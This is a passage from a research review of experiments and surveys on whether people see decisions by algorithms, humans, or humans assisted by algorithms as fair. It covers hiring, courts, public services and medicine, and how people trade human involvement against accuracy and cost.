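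Starke and Lünich had predicted that people would expect better results from the algorithm than from politicians, but found the reverse. When they asked how automated each process seemed, participants gave the combined process 4.16 out of 5, the algorithm alone 4.52, and the existing process 2.11. Participants therefore accepted a process they saw as largely automated, as long as politicians passed the result. This is a more relaxed attitude than the American school admissions ratings suggest. But a budget doesn't judge individuals, so there are no personal files that a politician might leave unread.

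Child protection is much closer to such a judgment. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments with 842 senior public administrators in Finland and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. The experiments varied how transparent the algorithm was and whether a human had discretion over the decision. Both transparency and human discretion made the decision seem more legitimate, with larger effects on administrators than on citizens. Administrators may have cared more because they know how much a case file leaves out, or because an algorithm would replace their own discretion, though they might also have been expected to welcome relief from a heavy caseload.

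In *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, Moritz (2025) and three co-authors pooled experiments on hiring and other personnel decisions from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Most of the studies compared a decision by an algorithm, such as whether to hire someone, with the same decision by a person. The analysis was under revision at a journal when Moritz submitted it as part of her doctoral dissertation.

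People reacted less favourably to decisions made by an algorithm than to those made by a human, with an average correlation of −.16. If one reaction to each kind of decision were picked at random, the reaction to the algorithm's decision would be the less favourable one about 59 times in 100. When the algorithm only assisted a human, the correlation was −.04, indistinguishable from zero. This supports the view that people object mainly to algorithms making the decision, rather than to their being involved.

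But the pattern held only for reactions to the decision system, such as perceived fairness and trust. Moritz also looked at reactions to the employer, such as how attractive people found it and whether they would pursue a job there. An algorithm that assisted a human did no better on these measures than one that decided alone (−.16 and −.13). An applicant may think a manager who uses an algorithm's score is as fair as one who doesn't, and still think less of a company that uses the software.

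Across personnel studies, Moritz found that a human with an algorithm was rated about as fair as a human alone, but no fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe two earlier studies with similar results. Simmons (2018) asked 600 people about bail decisions and found no difference in perceived fairness between a judge who used a computer program and one who did not. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees rated a human working with an algorithm about as fair as a human alone. Adding an algorithm to a human decision-maker therefore seldom seems to make decisions look less fair, but it may not make them look fairer either.

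In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk instead of reading a written story. They used it for a minor matter, renewing an ID card, and a serious one, social housing. Participants dealt with AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human whom AI advised. This was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person behind the scenes ran what looked like an automatic system.

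The ratings showed no significant effect of either the arrangement or the stakes, but with about 14 people per arrangement, the study could reliably detect only a gap of around one standard deviation or more. The largest gap in the American experiment was about a third of that. In the interviews, which are more informative, people valued human involvement but wanted the oversight to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted a conversation before the decision, to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards if they needed to appeal, so a supervisor who checks the AI's output without speaking to the applicant would not give them what they wanted.

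### A signature or a reason

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that the reason given for a decision can matter more than who made it. They showed official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course to 4,250 people, a sample that matched the German population in age, gender and education. Half saw letters with an official's signature. The others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

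On average, the German participants rated the human decisions about 0.42 points fairer on a seven-point scale. This is more than the 0.25-point difference between the human alone and the algorithm alone in the American experiment, although the German participants learned much less about the human. A signature was enough to make the decision seem fairer, even though it doesn't show that anyone studied the case.

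Henning and Langenbach also varied the explanation. In the case of the mother whose child did not get a daycare place, some participants saw only the refusal. Others also read either an uninformative statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations or the general criteria for allocating places. The remaining participants read the criteria and a reason specific to her case, either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

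Every explanation raised the ratings, including the empty one about regulations. Specific reasons raised them most, and raised them more for automated decisions than for human ones. The gap between human and automated decisions was almost half a point or more when the letter gave no specific reason, and about 0.2 when it did. With a specific reason, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 for the master's course but remained at 0.26 or 0.36 for daycare, depending on the type of reason.

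In their regression results, an automated decision that stated which facts had led to it scored about 0.6 points higher on fairness than a signed decision with no explanation. An agency that has a person sign unexplained refusals could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by automating them and explaining each one. Keeping the official and adding the explanation could make them seem fairer still, since signed letters with specific reasons scored highest.

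Higher fairness ratings don't necessarily change what people do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes 2024 research in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again.

### When people rate the algorithm as fairer

Several researchers have found people rating algorithms as fairer than humans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise three of these studies:

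- Araujo and colleagues (2020) found similar ratings for algorithms and humans overall, but people rated the algorithm as fairer when the consequences were severe.
- Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) surveyed students about university admissions. The students rated an algorithm's decisions as fairer than an admissions committee's, and its procedure as less biased.
- Miller and Keiser (2021) compared police officers with automated red-light cameras. Black participants preferred the cameras when they had seen a picture suggesting that black people were underrepresented in the local police.

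Such results are to be expected because the findings vary so much. In Moritz's personnel studies, the average correlation across all reactions was −.13, but the underlying effects had a standard deviation of about .23, combining the variation within and between studies. If those effects follow a bell curve, more than a quarter favour the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also conclude that perceptions of fairness depend on the context, citing a review of 58 studies, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022). But "context" is a broad term that covers the task, the stakes, the human the algorithm would replace and the respondents.

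Perceived fairness depends on the task. Nagtegaal found that public employees rated humans as fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms as fairer for simple ones. This fits the synthesis that MIT Sloan described. Its co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that greater capability is not enough for people to prefer AI if the task calls for attention to the individual. A red-light camera is probably more capable than a human at its task and doesn't need to consider the individual, because the driver either went through the light or didn't.

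The type of task explains the results on university admissions less well, because they differ even though the task is much the same. Marcinkowski's students preferred the algorithm, but Henning and Langenbach's participants rated human decisions on a master's course as fairer, at least without a specific reason, and Americans preferred a school admissions board to an algorithm alone.

One possible explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Starke and Lünich describe the students' preference as one about fair outcomes, whereas the American experiment asked about the procedure. The German results make this less convincing, because Henning and Langenbach asked about both and the answers had a correlation of .88. People who thought the outcome fair usually thought the procedure fair too.

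The stakes don't explain why the two sets of findings differ either. Araujo and colleagues found that people favoured the algorithm when the consequences were severe. In the personnel studies, reactions to algorithms were slightly worse when the decision affected people personally (−.14) than when it did not (−.09). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found no difference between the procedures people wanted for themselves and for the public. But in the American healthcare poll, far more people refused AI for diagnosis than for translation.

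Some of this confusion may come from changing the stakes and the human decision-maker at the same time. In the study by Araujo and colleagues, one of the minor decisions was a parking fine, which involves a parking official, and one of the serious ones was whether to bring criminal charges, which involves a prosecutor. People who preferred an algorithm to the prosecutor may have been thinking about the prosecutor rather than the stakes.

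Expected bias in the human explains more of the results. In the American experiment, the average rating of the algorithm alone varied little across settings, from 4.50 to 4.71. The average for the human alone ranged from 4.51 for the police officer to 5.15 for the school admissions board. The algorithm matched the human in policing mainly because people rated the human lower there. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this reflects a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They can't be sure, because the settings differ in other ways. A board may seem fairer than a single officer because several people have to agree.

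Miller and Keiser's result is better evidence on this point, because the picture of the police force changed while the task stayed the same. But people who distrust the human decision-maker may still want that person involved. In the policing setting, participants' ratings were half a point higher for an officer who used an algorithm and analysed every case than for either the officer or the algorithm alone. They may have hoped that the officer and the algorithm would catch each other's errors.

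Who took part could also explain some of the disagreement, but it is hard to say how much. Marcinkowski and colleagues surveyed students, who have recent experience of admissions and may have had a particular committee in mind. Age and education affect ratings, though not always in the same direction. Older people gave lower fairness ratings in the American experiment and slightly higher ones in two of the three German settings. These ratings combine human and automated decisions, so they don't show which age group minds automation more.

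The same problem arises with race. Black participants in the American experiment gave higher ratings than others across the four arrangements as a whole, with no sign of a special preference for the algorithm. They rated the accuracy of the algorithm alone at 5.34, compared with 4.68 among everyone else, but the difference across all arrangements was larger, at 5.65 to 4.75.

Nationality may matter more than any of these traits. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found East-West divides in attitudes to AI in decision-making. The experiments with the most detailed results took place in the United States and Germany, where many people can expect an official to read their file reasonably fairly. In countries where they can't, people might rate a human deciding alone as low as the American police officer, or lower.

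## Why do people object to being judged by an algorithm alone?

Suppose software rejects someone for the claims job. She might complain that it took no account of how well she handles upset customers, that she isn't like the people whose records it learned from, or that nobody let her explain the two-year gap in her CV. Or she might think that machines shouldn't judge people at all, that they make stupid mistakes she can't correct, or that nobody will answer for the result. Researchers have studied all six complaints, and the remedies differ. Better data might satisfy an applicant who thinks the software knows too little about her, but not one who thinks no machine should judge her.

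Finding out why people rate a procedure as unfair is harder than measuring the rating. The most convincing method is to change one thing, such as whether the applicant gets a hearing, and see whether the gap in ratings between human and algorithmic decisions changes. Researchers also use mediation analysis, in which they ask participants what they believe about a procedure and calculate how much of the gap those beliefs account for. This is weaker evidence, because someone who dislikes a procedure for one reason may criticise everything else about it too.

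### It leaves out what can't be counted

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argue that people see algorithms as reductionist. People assume that software reduces an employee to numbers, which leaves out qualities such as leadership, and that it ignores how those numbers relate to each other. For example, a manager might know that an employee's sales fell because she spent the spring training two new colleagues, but software that records only sales would have no record of the training.

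In their first experiment, 199 people on Mechanical Turk read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either an algorithm or the division managers chose which half. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the managers 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm 4.21. The difference did not vary significantly between promotions and layoffs, so sympathy for people who lose their jobs can't explain the gap.

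Participants thought the algorithm considered things like hours worked and client billing about as much as the managers did, but considered leadership, attitude and potential less (4.53, compared with 5.43 for the managers). They also guessed that the algorithm considered more factors in total, about 7.5 compared with 6, so they apparently objected to the kind of information it used rather than the amount.

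Newman and colleagues then varied what the process measured. They asked 1,654 employees of a large private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The process was run by an HR team or an algorithm, and considered either numbers, such as project completion rates, or qualities, such as leadership skills and potential for growth. If people object to algorithms only because they expect algorithms to ignore such qualities, the gap between the algorithm and the HR team should close when the algorithm considers them.

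Employees gave the team an average fairness rating of 3.52 and the algorithm 3.35, and the difference did not depend significantly on whether the decision-maker considered qualities or numbers. Considering qualities raised the ratings by 0.28, more than replacing the algorithm with people did. Both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so the employees did not much like either process. The gap between team and algorithm was tiny. A randomly chosen employee who read about the team would give a higher rating than one who read about the algorithm only about 53 times in 100.

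The explanation could still hold if people don't believe an algorithm can make sense of personal qualities, whatever the employer claims. Newman and colleagues tested this on 213 students preparing for a video interview that they believed could put them on a shortlist for future jobs. The students expected either an algorithm or an HR professional to score them. Some also read what the evaluator would look for, including insightful ideas, facial expressions and tone of voice. This extra detail made the HR professional seem fairer, but not the algorithm.

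Without the detail, however, the students saw no clear difference in fairness between the human and the algorithm. A general belief that algorithms are reductionist should have produced a gap there too. Students may not credit a human evaluator with seeing the whole person until they have some reason to think he will try.

### It misses what is particular to me

A patient might accept that software considers everything that matters in a typical case and still worry that she isn't typical. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge call this worry "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which reports experiments on whether people would use medical care from a computer. In one experiment, they offered business students a free stress assessment. Forty percent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, but just over a quarter did when a computer would. The students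 couldn't directly compare the accuracy of the two, so some may have expected the doctor to do better. However, people also preferred a human in experiments where they read that the two were equally accurate.

To find the cause, Longoni and colleagues looked for conditions that made the resistance stronger or weaker. It was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the computer's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the computer only supported a doctor's decision. Because the researchers varied those last three conditions themselves, the results are better evidence of a cause than a correlation between two sets of opinions would be.

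The result about other patients is hard to reconcile with the personnel experiments. In most of Newman's experiments on Mechanical Turk, participants judged a company's treatment of its employees, not of themselves, and still rated the algorithm lower. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people wanted much the same procedures for the public as for themselves. People's belief in their own uniqueness can't explain why they object on behalf of strangers, so at least part of the objection must have another cause.

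Medicine also differs from selection decisions such as hiring because a doctor and a patient both want the right diagnosis, and a computer that misses something unusual about the patient harms her. A job applicant may want some unusual things about her to go unnoticed. Someone with a rare talent has reason to fear a system that treats her like everyone else with the same qualifications, but someone with an odd work history might welcome it.

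In their reply to a critique, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and Bonezzi describe uniqueness neglect as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance, rather than a reason to refuse AI outright. A patient can dislike being treated by a computer and still choose it because it is better or cheaper.

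### Nobody hears me or tells me why

Psychologists have long known that people are more willing to accept a bad result if they had a chance to put their case. An algorithm that works from a form doesn't give them that chance. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether this explains why people want human judges. Participants read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. The researchers varied whether the party got a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning people could follow how the judge reached it.

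Participants rated the AI judge as less fair overall, but a hearing and an interpretable decision each reduced the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that an AI judge can sometimes seem just as fair as a human judge. They call this "algorithmic offsetting" because a good procedure makes up for some of the perceived fairness the AI judge loses by not being human. But a court that can hold hearings could also hold them before a human judge, so offsetting doesn't show that people are indifferent between human and AI judges when everything else is equal.

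The same experiments also count against the idea that people object mainly because nobody hears them. Chen and colleagues found that the human judge's advantage in the ratings came more from expectations of an accurate result and thorough consideration of the case than from beliefs about whether the party could speak or whether the judge understood the party's point of view. People may value a hearing before an AI judge more as a sign that it will consider the case properly than as a chance to be heard.

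One of Newman's experiments supports this. 197 students read about an annual performance review in which employees could record a video to explain their achievements and put their figures in context. The students still rated the review as less fair when an algorithm conducted it (3.87) than when a manager did (4.35), and felt more strongly that it would reduce them to a number. The chance to explain their work is apparently of limited value to people who doubt that the reviewer can understand the explanation.

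A human listener can also be hostile. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had applied for food benefits in the United States and been rejected at least once. Suspicious caseworkers had made applicants feel like criminals, and even neutral ones left some feeling guilty for asking. After trying a chatbot that explained the rules, participants expected people to speak more freely to it because they would feel less watched. This chatbot had no power to turn applicants down, and they might have been more guarded with one that decided their case. Still, the interviews show that people don't always miss contact with a human.

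Explanations have clearer effects than hearings, but the kind of explanation matters. Students in the video interview experiment were told in general terms what the algorithm would look for, and this did not help. Henning and Langenbach's German participants rated automated refusals as much fairer when the letter gave a reason specific to the case, but only a little fairer when it gave general criteria. People seem to want to know why a particular decision was made more than how the system works.

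The two kinds of specific reason that Henning and Langenbach tested did about equally well across the three settings. In the daycare case, though, participants rated the decision about 0.4 points fairer when the letter said the mother's chosen centres were full than when it said she could have had a place further away. The second letter was arguably more useful, but it may have sounded as if the refusal was her fault.

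When an official signed the refusal for the master's course, it scored about as well with an empty statement about the applicable regulations as with a specific reason. An automated refusal scored much better with the specific reason. Participants may have assumed that an official had good reasons whether or not he gave them, but wanted to see the software's reasons. If so, reasons matter more to people when a decision is automated, yet German law exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons.

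Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people overestimate how well they understand how doctors reach a diagnosis. When participants had to explain the process, their confidence in their understanding fell, and it fell further for doctors than for algorithms. People who complain that an algorithm is a "black box" are therefore comparing it with a human mind that they can't see into either. Short explanations of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it, including in an advertising test for a skin cancer app.

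But not every researcher finds that explanations matter so much. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) compared several styles of explanation for automated decisions. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several. When participants saw the same style throughout, differences between the cases outweighed any effect of style. The single-style test is more realistic, because a rejected applicant usually gets only one letter. However, the study compared different explanations with one another, while the largest effect in Germany came from giving a specific reason instead of none.

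### A machine has no mind

Some people may object because they think that judging others requires the ability to think and feel, which they believe machines lack. Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies of this idea in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Participants considered driving, legal, medical and military decisions in which someone could be harmed, and generally did not want a machine to make them. Their aversion was related to how much they thought a machine could think and feel. It persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, which suggests that expecting bad results is not their only reason for objecting.

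Bigman and Gray also tried to overcome the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, describing it as more capable of feeling, or making it seem more expert. Some of these changes helped, but none easily overcame the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice was one that helped, which fits the evidence from hiring, where people object much less to software that assists a manager than to software that makes the decision.

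The evidence that this explanation accounts for people's ratings is mixed, although it seems to fit how many people talk about machines. Participants in the robot court experiments did not seem to prefer the human judge mainly because they expected him to understand the party's perspective. Someone who expects a police officer to dislike her may also be glad that a machine feels no spite, even though it feels no sympathy either. Black participants' preference for red-light cameras over an unrepresentative police force is hard to explain if people always want a judge with a mind.

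A newer survey asked instead whether people want an AI to reason as a human would. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, described three systems to 150 Americans. The first couldn't explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained itself accurately, and its designers had made it reason like "a thoughtful, informed person". When asked to assume that all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants said they could imagine at least one scenario in which they would prefer the third.

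That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a participant only had to think of one scenario. When Keswani and colleagues asked about 16 uses, a clear majority chose the human-like system in five, including deciding bail eligibility, allocating medical resources and selecting military targets. Many participants had no preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. The descriptions also weren't neutral, since few people would choose "foreign" reasoning over that of a thoughtful person.

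None of the three systems was a human, so the survey can't show whether people who want human-like reasoning would be satisfied with software that provides it. They may object only to how machines reason, which engineers could in principle change, or they may object to machines as such and still want a person. Bigman and Gray's participants seem closer to objecting to machines as such.

### It makes mistakes and I can't correct them

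In several of the experiments on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants predicted from MBA students' applications how well the students would do. They could earn money for accuracy, and chose whether to rely on their own predictions or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's predictions and how accurate they were were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen that it was more accurate than the humans.

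In 2018, according to Newman and colleagues, the same three psychologists found that people were more comfortable using an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output by as little as 2%. The participants seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much.

Participants in both sets of experiments were using the algorithm, and nobody asked the students whose success they were predicting. The experiments therefore don't show whether a rejected applicant would also feel better if someone could adjust her score. The person making the adjustment would gain control over the prediction, but she would have no more than before.

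Newman and colleagues tested whether letting people adjust an algorithm's decisions makes them seem fairer to those affected. They asked 189 people to rate a company's method for setting annual bonuses. In one version an algorithm set the bonuses, and in another the HR team could then raise or lower them by up to 10%. In a third the HR team decided but could consult an algorithm, and in the last the team decided alone. Participants rated the two algorithm-led versions as less fair than the two human-led ones, by nearly half a standard deviation. Newman and colleagues conclude that the power to make small adjustments does little to make the process seem fairer to the people affected. But with only about 47 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

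Control doesn't seem to be what people want most from AI in general, either. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rank systems for allocating kidneys and driving cars. The systems differed in how they reasoned and in whether people could understand or modify them. Participants ranked a human-like system they could understand but not modify above a machine-like one they could understand and modify.

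It is uncertain whether people also forgive algorithms less when the mistakes affect them. Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, found that people were less angry at a company whose algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than at one whose staff did. Participants also thought the algorithm was less likely to have a prejudiced motive. But people can be less angry without trusting the algorithm again. A woman might feel less insulted by a biased program than by a sexist manager and still be just as determined not to be judged by it.

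### Nobody answers for it

People may want a human involved in a decision so that there is someone to hold responsible. If a manager rejects a job applicant for a bad reason, the applicant can, at least in principle, find out who the manager is, demand an explanation, and complain about him. If software rejects her, the employer can blame the company that sold it, and the seller can blame the employer's data, which records the choices of managers who may have left years ago.

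The experiments on discrimination give some support to the worry that a company could use software to escape blame, at least in the eyes of onlookers. Participants were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated. But the experiments show how people assign blame after something goes wrong. They do not show that people rate algorithms as unfair because they foresee this.

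Responsibility explains the most recent evidence on judges better than most of the other complaints do. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants again saw an algorithm as less fair than a human judge. The gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority, even if the human gave the case only minimal scrutiny.

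A judge who barely looks at a case can't learn much about the individual defendant and isn't listening closely. If people objected to the algorithm mainly because it gave them no individual attention, a cursory review should not have satisfied them. But such a judge is still a person with the authority to decide, who has put his name to the result. The signatures on German letters made decisions seem fairer without any sign that the official had studied the case, and they could have worked in the same way.

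Participants may also have assumed that the judge would step in if something looked wrong, so they might have been thinking about errors rather than blame. Minimal review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants, but only partly for some others. One possible explanation is that people with less confidence in the courts reasonably want more from a judge than a signature.

These results differ from those on bonuses, where some human involvement did not seem to help. One difference is that the HR team could change the algorithm's figure by no more than 10%, while the judge could reject the recommendation altogether. But in the earlier American experiment on school admissions, the official had the final say and still scored lower than a human alone if he analysed only some cases. Perhaps people assume that a judge takes responsibility for his decisions in a way that an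 admissions official doesn't. An experiment would have to vary authority, scrutiny and responsibility separately to find out.

### The objection depends on the task

All six complaints are more plausible for some decisions than for others, as Min Kyung Lee showed in *Understanding perception of algorithmic management* (2018). Her participants read about four decisions that a manager or an algorithm might make at work. For assigning tasks and drawing up schedules, which seemed to call for mechanical skills, people found the algorithm as fair and trustworthy as the manager. For hiring and evaluating employees, which seemed to call for human skills, they found the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy, and it aroused more negative feelings.

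The pattern fits best with the complaints about unmeasured qualities and the lack of a mind, since it takes no insight into a person's character to see that two people can't take the same shift. If people disliked machines in general, they should have disliked them in all four cases. If they disliked being subject to a machine's decisions, they should have objected to schedules too, because a bad schedule can keep an employee from spending evenings with her children.

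Lee also asked participants to explain their answers. They attributed managers' fairness to their authority and algorithms' fairness to their efficiency and objectivity. Some liked being evaluated by a manager because a good evaluation would bring recognition. An employee may want a human to judge her partly because praise from a program means little to her, which would fit Newman's finding that people also objected when the algorithm was granting promotions.

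Lee's study is eight years old, and her participants answered before software could discuss a cover letter with its writer. Tasks that seemed to require a human in 2018 may not seem to now. There is no sign in the polls that people have stopped objecting to automated hiring, but we can't tell from them whether people still object for the same reasons.

When people answer in their own words, they raise complaints that rating scales can miss. The title of the study by Binns and colleagues comes from a participant who objected to "reducing a human being to a percentage". Participants talked about indignity, arbitrary decisions and generalisation, meaning that a system judged someone by what other people had done. For example, a careful driver might pay more for insurance because drivers like him have more accidents. He might think this unfair even if the insurer's statistics are accurate, because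 he hasn't had an accident.

That last complaint overlaps with uniqueness neglect but differs from it. The patient worries that the computer will get her case wrong, whereas the driver may accept that the insurer has estimated his risk correctly and still object to paying for what other people did. Human underwriters use the same statistics, so replacing the software with a person would help him only if that person set them aside.

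### Would a better algorithm remove the objection?

That depends on which complaint people have and on what "better" means. The table separates greater accuracy from other changes an employer or agency might make.

| Complaint | What would answer it | Would greater accuracy be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out what can't be counted | Convincing evidence that it takes such qualities into account | Possibly, if people took accuracy as that evidence |
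| It misses what is particular to me | A decision tailored to the person | Only if it was accurate for unusual people too |
| Nobody hears me or tells me why | A chance to speak and a specific reason | No |
| A machine has no mind | A human, or software that people believe can understand | No |
| It makes mistakes and I can't correct them | Fewer mistakes and a way to correct them | Partly |
| Nobody answers for it | A person or organisation that takes responsibility | No |

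The evidence is mixed on whether people object because they expect algorithms to be less accurate. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for much of the human judge's advantage in the robot court experiments, which suggests people would object less to an algorithm if they thought it made better decisions. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that the penalty for an algorithm alone hardly changed when they adjusted for how accurate people expected it to be. The robot court study also counted thoroughness, which people may judge separately from accuracy. An applicant can believe a formula picks the right people more often than a manager does and still think it didn't consider her properly.

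When researchers tell participants that a human and a computer are equally accurate, many still prefer the human, so accuracy can't be all that people care about. But they might choose the computer if it were much more accurate, since a preference between equals may be weak. Longoni and Bonezzi describe resistance to the computer as one consideration among several, so a large enough improvement in accuracy could lead a patient to accept the computer while still disliking that it isn't human.

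In experiments, researchers have narrowed the gap mostly without changing the quality of the predictions. They added a hearing, gave a specific reason, described the care as personalised, or put a human in charge. An employer could do some of these things for show, for example by sending a personal-sounding letter after an impersonal process. Participants in the judicial experiments were satisfied even with a judge who hardly looked at the case.

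An employer that really improves its software has the opposite problem. Suppose the insurer halves the number of good applicants it rejects. The people who now get interviews would benefit, but everyone else would receive the same email as before. A rejected applicant sees only her own decision, so she can tell whether anyone gave her a reason but not how often the software is right.

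## Do people give up human involvement for accuracy, speed or cost?

Most people will give up some human involvement for other things they want, such as accurate decisions or low costs. In some experiments with real jobs or money at stake, majorities even chose AI when they could have had a human for free, which is hard to reconcile with the polls. But in the largest of these experiments a human still made the decision, and in another only a few euros were at stake.

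### The weight of one feature

A conjoint experiment can show how much people care about human involvement relative to a system's other features. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran one with 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. Participants saw pairs of imaginary systems for processing permit applications and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The systems differed in six features, including the algorithm's accuracy, the cost per application, whether applicants could appeal, and how much of the decision the algorithm made. The algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision, and a human administrator made the rest.

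Every participant compared five pairs of systems for work visas, then five pairs for parking permits. Each saw one of two versions of the parking task, in which the council issued permits either by location, with little discretion, or according to need and caring responsibilities, with a lot of discretion.

The researchers set each feature at random, independently of the others, so systems with 99% accuracy cost about the same on average as those with 80% and offered appeals about as often. If participants chose the more accurate systems more often, accuracy was the reason. The size of that difference is called the average marginal component effect, and it serves as the feature's weight. For visas it was 18 percentage points, which means that participants chose systems with 99% accuracy in roughly 59% of their comparisons and those with 80% accuracy in roughly 41%.

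These are the effects on how often people chose a system, in percentage points:

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Highest cost (£1,000 for visas, £100 for parking) instead of £10 | −20 | −18 | −18 |
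| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Giving a human 75% of the decision raised a visa system's chances of being chosen from about 48% to 52%. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% had twice that effect. For parking permits, human involvement had a 3-point effect when decisions involved little discretion, which was only borderline significant, and a 1-point effect when they involved a lot, which was indistinguishable from zero.

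Human involvement mattered least for permits that depended on need. This is odd, because people who complain that algorithms leave out what can't be counted should most want a human to judge how badly a carer needs a parking space. Horvath and colleagues conclude that participants preferred to cap the human's share at 25% in this task, but the evidence is thin, because the 25% share had a borderline effect of 4 points and the larger shares had effects of 1 point each. Participants may have worried that officials with wide discretion would favour some residents over others, but the researchers didn't ask them.

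The visa figures also suggest roughly how much accuracy participants would give up for human involvement. If ten points of accuracy are worth 8 points of support, then the 4 points for human involvement are worth about five points of accuracy, or 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 applications. Human involvement therefore mattered to participants, even though they cared more about other things. This estimate assumes that they took the accuracy figure to cover the whole system, when it described only the algorithm. They probably did, because accuracy mattered about as much when the algorithm made only 25% of the decision.

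How important a feature seems relative to others depends on the range of values the researchers choose for it. The most expensive visa system cost a hundred times as much as the cheapest, and participants didn't have to pay for it. If it had cost £12 instead of £1,000, cost would probably have seemed unimportant compared with human involvement. Participants never saw a system with no humans in it, because an administrator processed the application even when the algorithm made the whole decision. They also couldn't choose a system without an algorithm, an option many people in polls would choose.

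Horvath and colleagues also expected people to mind a system's faults, such as high cost or inaccuracy, less when a human was more involved in the decision. Across the three tasks, the researchers tested 66 combinations of human involvement with another feature. Only one was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In that case, people minded the £100 parking system less if a human made 75% of the decision. They may have been willing to pay for an official's time, but the result could easily be luck.

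Participants cared much more about being able to appeal. In every task, removing the appeal lowered a system's chances by 9 to 12 points, at least twice the effect of human involvement. Participants weren't told who would hear the appeal, but many probably imagined a person. If so, they cared more about being able to reach a human when a decision went wrong than about having one involved in every decision.

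Some people may also care a lot about human involvement even when the average effect is small. Participants who would rather deal with an official than use an app chose visa systems with a 75% human share in 54% of the comparisons that included them, and systems with no human share in 47%. Participants who liked apps showed no such preference. Knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

### How many missed cancers is transparency worth?

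Researchers in Germany have used the same method to study other safeguards. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports how more than 3,000 people chose among algorithms that predict where burglaries will happen or who will develop skin cancer. The algorithms varied in how many burglaries or cancers they caught, how much they cost each household, whether anyone outside the software company could examine them, and whether stakeholders had a say in the design. Participants could also choose to have no algorithm.

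In the first study, which covered only burglary, participants valued letting the police see how the algorithm worked about as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries in every 100. In the second, which covered both subjects, transparency was worth about 4 percentage points when the algorithms caught 5% to 15% of cases, and more than 6 when they caught 85% to 95%. Participants in the first study preferred an algorithm that predicted only 10% of burglaries to having no algorithm, even if only the software company could examine it and no stakeholders had a say.

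The gains in effectiveness for which people would trade away transparency and stakeholder involvement were not always small, although the researchers conclude that they were. A gain of 4.5 percentage points would nearly double the success of an algorithm that predicts 5% of burglaries. And when the algorithms caught most skin cancers, participants cared enough about how the system worked that they would have accepted about six more missed cases in every 100 in return for some transparency.

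Participants also saw only the share of burglaries or cancers that the algorithm caught. They were not told about false alarms, such as extra patrols on quiet streets or needless skin checks. An algorithm that flagged everyone would catch every case, so people who had considered this might have valued outside scrutiny more.

Half of the participants in the first study were told that human experts predicted only 2.1% of burglaries, less than half as many as the worst algorithm they could choose. This did not change their choices. The studies did not vary whether a human took part, and in both settings the algorithm only informed the police officers or doctors who act on its predictions. The results therefore show what oversight of an algorithm people would give up, but not whether they would give up the officer or doctor.

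### An AI interviewer and a human decision

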